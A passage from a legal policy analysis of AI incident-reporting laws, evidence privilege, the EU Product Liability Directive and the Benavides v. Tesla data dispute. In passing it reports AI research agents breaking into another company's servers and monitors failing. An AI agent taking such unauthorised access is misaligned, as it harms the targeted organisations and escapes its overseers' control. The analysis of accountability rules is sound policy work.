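Starting in 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Her announcement put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill lawmakers passed in June. The higher maximum for repeat offenses may matter to a company that has had dozens of incidents, but even $3 million is a small sum for a developer with billions in revenue.

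The two versions also differed on when the 72 hours began. In the June bill, the period began when the developer learned of an incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had happened. In Hochul's announcement, it began when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. The June wording is better because a company can postpone a determination, as GM did with its ignition switch.

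A short deadline in one state can also speed up reports to other states. Once a developer has described an incident to New York within 72 hours, it gains little by making California wait 15 days. This works only if New York's law covers the incident.

### When a company may refuse

Companies sometimes have good legal reasons to withhold evidence, so a penalty for non-cooperation has to allow for them. The most familiar is attorney-client privilege, which protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. OpenAI's lawyers could withhold their notes of an interview with an engineer, but the state could still obtain the engineer's own logs.

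Companies try to extend the protection by having lawyers commission their technical reviews. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank argued that it didn't have to hand over a security firm's report on the breach because the firm had written it for the bank's lawyers. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020, finding that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer that routinely investigates every loss of control would face the same difficulty. The protection is even narrower in EU competition cases, because the EU's highest court held in Akzo Nobel (2010) that it does not cover advice from in-house lawyers.

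Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for refusing an investigator. A model's design may be worth billions, but a court can usually order the company to produce it under strict limits on who may see it. California law also restricts what officials may reveal from subpoenaed records. The objection is stronger when a law requires publication. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, xAI called this both a seizure of its trade secrets and compelled speech. A court refused to suspend the law, and MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported in July that Bonta was asking an appeals court to uphold that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing.

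A demand can also be too broad. In Hale v. Henkel (1906), an officer of a company in the tobacco trade refused to give a grand jury the company's records. The Supreme Court found the subpoena unreasonably broad because it covered so many of them that complying might have stopped the business. The same objection would apply to a demand for every log from billions of OpenAI's test runs, but not to a demand for a list of the incidents OpenAI has already identified. The state's complaint about "the full universe of incidents" covers only those the company knows about.

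The officer in Hale also argued that the records might incriminate the company. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the constitutional right against self-incrimination belongs to people and that he could not claim it for a corporation. In Braswell v. United States (1988), the Court went further and held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him personally. He can still refuse to testify about his own conduct, so an OpenAI engineer could remain silent while the company handed over his messages.

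EU law gives companies a little more protection against self-incrimination. Orkem v. Commission (1989) set the limit on forced admissions in competition investigations, after a French chemical company objected to questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The court allowed questions about facts, such as who had attended meetings, but struck down questions that would have made the company admit to agreeing to fix prices. By analogy, an investigator could ask OpenAI which monitors failed in July, but perhaps not which ones it knew to be inadequate. In the EU too, people have a broader right than companies. The court held in DB v. Consob (2021) that regulators cannot punish a person for refusing to give answers that might expose him to a criminal penalty or a similar one.

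A law can allow all these objections and still require a company to respond. It could give the company two weeks to list each document it is withholding and the legal ground for doing so, and fine it for each day the list is missing. A judge would then decide the doubtful claims. The company could argue for months without penalty that an interview is privileged, but it would have to disclose within the two weeks that the interview existed.

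### Federal proposals and promises

No general federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. It is a crime to lie to a federal agency or to falsify records to impede one, as Cruise was charged with doing, but a company can usually keep quiet about an incident if nobody has questioned it. Rules for particular products, such as NHTSA's crash order and the FDA's device reports, cover some uses of AI, but not a research agent that breaks into another company's servers.

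A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would add daily penalties, which would make it more important to determine the day the company should have reported.

For now, the federal government relies mainly on promises. On September 29, OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to more internal oversight and independent auditing. Duball describes the accord as a nonbinding framework. In early December, the White House gave six of the companies until the end of the month to form safety teams and hire auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Missing that deadline does not itself break any law.

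A broken promise could still lead to a lawsuit for deception. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead consumers, and Duball notes reports that the agency was about to expand an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said after the signing that the companies would have to make their commitments more specific. Auditors and regulators need specific commitments to check, but each one also gives a future plaintiff a clearer statement to compare with the company's conduct. Without a statute that sets the minimum, a cautious company has good reason to keep its promises vague.

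## European product liability: withheld evidence as grounds to presume a defect

Under a new European Union law on defective products, if an injured person sues and the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. In California, by comparison, a judge or jury may consider a company's suppression of evidence when weighing the rest of the case. The EU rule combines penalizing non-cooperation with penalizing harm, because a company that breaches its duty to cooperate makes the claim for harm easier to win, and it works without a regulator.

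### What the law covers and where it is in force

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes a manufacturer pay for the damage a defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The new directive expressly counts software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or on the developer's servers.

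The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market or enter commercial use there after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9, which had left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one. An AI product sold earlier stays under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification, so developers and claimants will probably argue about which updates qualify.

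Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* tracked the progress of all 27 states in the summer of 2026. To the states that had finished by then, the table adds Germany, which finished in October.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by the summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
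| First steps by the summer | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by the summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the others may have finished since, but at least two were running late. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on October 23, and the government had not introduced a bill by December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Sweden's bill would take effect on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

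A country's delay in writing a directive into national law matters because a person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until that happens. In the meantime, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue the government for the delay.

### Articles 9 and 10, step by step

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

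Article 9 requires a company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal if the claimant has sued, requests the evidence, and presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. She does not have to prove the claim first. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so she cannot search all the company's files in the hope of finding something. A trade secret does not automatically excuse the company from disclosure, because the court can redact documents or restrict who sees them.

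The court can also order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is millions of lines of logs. Under the preamble, this includes documents the company would have to create by compiling its records. National laws may differ on whether courts can demand such documents. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that Denmark's draft expressly allows it. Finland's draft lets a court order only how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for disobeying these orders. A claimant might therefore get a timeline of an AI agent's actions in Denmark but only the logs in Finland.

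Article 10 then lets the court presume what the claimant cannot prove.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence under Article 9 | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
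| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The first presumption applies whatever the company's reason for failing to disclose the evidence. The last one is for cases where even full disclosure isn't enough, which may happen with AI systems whose faults nobody can reproduce or trace. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity and says the claimant need not explain how the system works. But she must still show that a defect, or its role in her injury, is likely.

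The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that something else caused the injury. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI developers will surely try this defense when a model does something unexpected, but under the preamble, a manufacturer would remain liable for harmful behavior if it designed the product to be able to develop unexpected behavior. Finland's draft does not allow the defense, while Germany has kept it.

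### An insulin app with logs on the developer's servers

Suppose a woman in Munich uses a phone app, first sold in 2027, that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. She normally takes about 6 units with dinner. One evening, she says, the app tells her to take 24. She injects them, her blood sugar drops sharply, and she falls and breaks her hip. The app does not show past recommendations, but the developer keeps them on its servers. The developer suspects that she entered the wrong meal.

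To make her claim plausible, she could produce the hospital's blood tests, her insulin pen's record of the 24 units, and her record of normal doses. She would then ask for that evening's logs, the model version, and other users' complaints about sudden jumps in dose. A court would probably grant these requests but refuse a request for all of the developer's training data.

| What happens to the logs | Likely result |
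|---|---|
| The developer refuses to disclose them | The court presumes a defect, and the developer has to rebut it without its best evidence |
| They show that the app recommended 24 units for an ordinary meal | She can prove the defect directly |
| They show that she entered four times as much carbohydrate as she ate | Her claim is much weaker, unless the app should have questioned such a figure |
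| They record her entries but not the recommended dose | The court may presume a defect if she shows that one is likely |
| The developer deleted them after 30 days, before she complained | Unclear, because the developer no longer has them |

If the developer refuses to disclose the logs, the court presumes only the defect. The claimant would then argue that a collapse in blood sugar is typical of an app that recommends too much insulin, so the court should presume causation too. The directive allows that presumption only if the defect "has been established", and it does not specify whether a presumed defect is enough. Without the logs, courts will also have to decide exactly which defect to presume.

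A bigger weakness is that Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so on a literal reading, deleting logs triggers no presumption of defect. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and must normally sue within ten years of the product's release. A developer that deletes its logs every month may have nothing left to disclose by the time a victim sues.

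A record-keeping law could fill this gap. According to the preamble, a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation should count as breaking a safety rule, which leads courts to presume a defect. It is less certain that a court would treat deleting logs the same way. A legislature that requires developers to keep logs could settle the question by stating that the requirement exists to protect users from injury.

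### Lost data in American courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies only if a party should have kept the data for a lawsuit that had begun or that it could foresee, the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the data, and the data can't be restored or replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order only the measures needed to repair the damage.

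A judge or jury may draw an *adverse inference*, a presumption that lost data were unfavorable to the party that lost them, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data in the lawsuit. The rule's drafters chose this standard in 2015 to replace decisions by some courts that allowed the inference for negligence alone. They worried that companies were storing far too much data for fear of losing some of it.

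The European presumption is easier to obtain and helps the claimant more. She need not prove intent, and the court presumes that the product was defective, not just that the missing evidence was unfavorable. But Article 10 and Rule 37(e) mostly cover different conduct. Article 10 penalizes a company for failing to disclose evidence it has, and an American judge can also punish that severely once the company disobeys an order. If a developer carelessly deleted its logs, neither rule clearly allows an inference in the victim's favor.

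### Benavides v. Tesla: data the company said it did not have

The lawsuit that led to the August 2025 verdict against Tesla involved a dispute over this kind of evidence. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

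The plaintiffs wanted the car's electronic record of the crash, but Tesla said it did not have the record. According to the *Washington Post*, a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the car, and Tesla later acknowledged that its servers had held a copy all along. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla replied that it had honestly believed it did not have the data.

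The record helped both sides. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected obstacles ahead and failed to prevent the crash, while Tesla stressed that McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation was Tesla's share of about $129 million in losses.

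Nobody can tell how much of the punitive award was for Tesla's handling of the data. According to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs' lawyer also argued that the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Shepardson reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, three state attorneys general asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal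 as pending that summer, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

Rule 37(e) would not have given the plaintiffs an inference over the recovered data, even if Tesla had meant to hide them, because the data were no longer lost. Article 10 might not have helped them before the recovery either, because a court that believed Tesla's answer would have concluded there was nothing to disclose. The European presumption therefore depends on somebody finding out that the company has the evidence, and few victims can hire a specialist to read a chip. If an AI system runs only on its developer's servers, victims have no chip to read. Courts could reduce the problem by requiring a developer to list the records its system normally creates and explain what happened to each one.

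The directive would have treated McGee's share of the blame differently, because a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes a victim. Tesla could have owed all $129 million in compensation and then tried to recover part of it from McGee. A European court would probably have put a lower value on the losses, though, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. In the pharmacy case, the pharmacist's approval would likewise not reduce what the developer owed, but the patient's decision to take aspirin might.

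### What a company still gains by withholding

Suppose the woman in Munich claims €150,000, and disclosing the logs would reveal that the same fault injured 400 other users who have never suspected the app. If they had similar claims, disclosure could expose the developer to another €60 million. If the developer refuses to disclose the logs and loses the case, it owes her €150,000, about what it would have owed her anyway.

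In the reporting model, the presumption raises q, the chance of proving the harm, for a victim who sues, but it doesn't raise C, the penalty for staying silent. A company therefore gains much less by hiding evidence from one claimant, but it still gains by hiding the fault from everyone else. Member states can add sanctions for failing to disclose, since the directive leaves these to national law. Without them, a developer with many unsuspecting victims may prefer to lose or settle the first case rather than disclose the evidence.

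Reports to a regulator would help because another user who reads about a dosing fault in a public incident database has a much better chance of making her own claim plausible. The directive also reduces one risk of reporting repairs, because releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

### Losses and victims the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property not used exclusively for work. It also covers destroyed or corrupted data, but not if the data were used even partly for work. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage is gone.

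Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves support a claim. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system has to rely on other laws, which may not include a similar presumption.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these people. It covered fault-based claims under national law, so it could have reached losses outside product liability. According to EUbusiness, it would mainly have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk AI systems and presume that a breach of a relevant duty caused the victim's damage. The presumption would have applied only if the victim proved the breach and a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. The victim would still have had to establish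 fault, which the Product Liability Directive does not require. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Neither directive would help where nobody was injured. After an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal, there is no claimant to ask for the logs, so the developer can withhold them without risking a presumption. The AI Office can fine a company for refusing to provide information whether or not anyone was injured.
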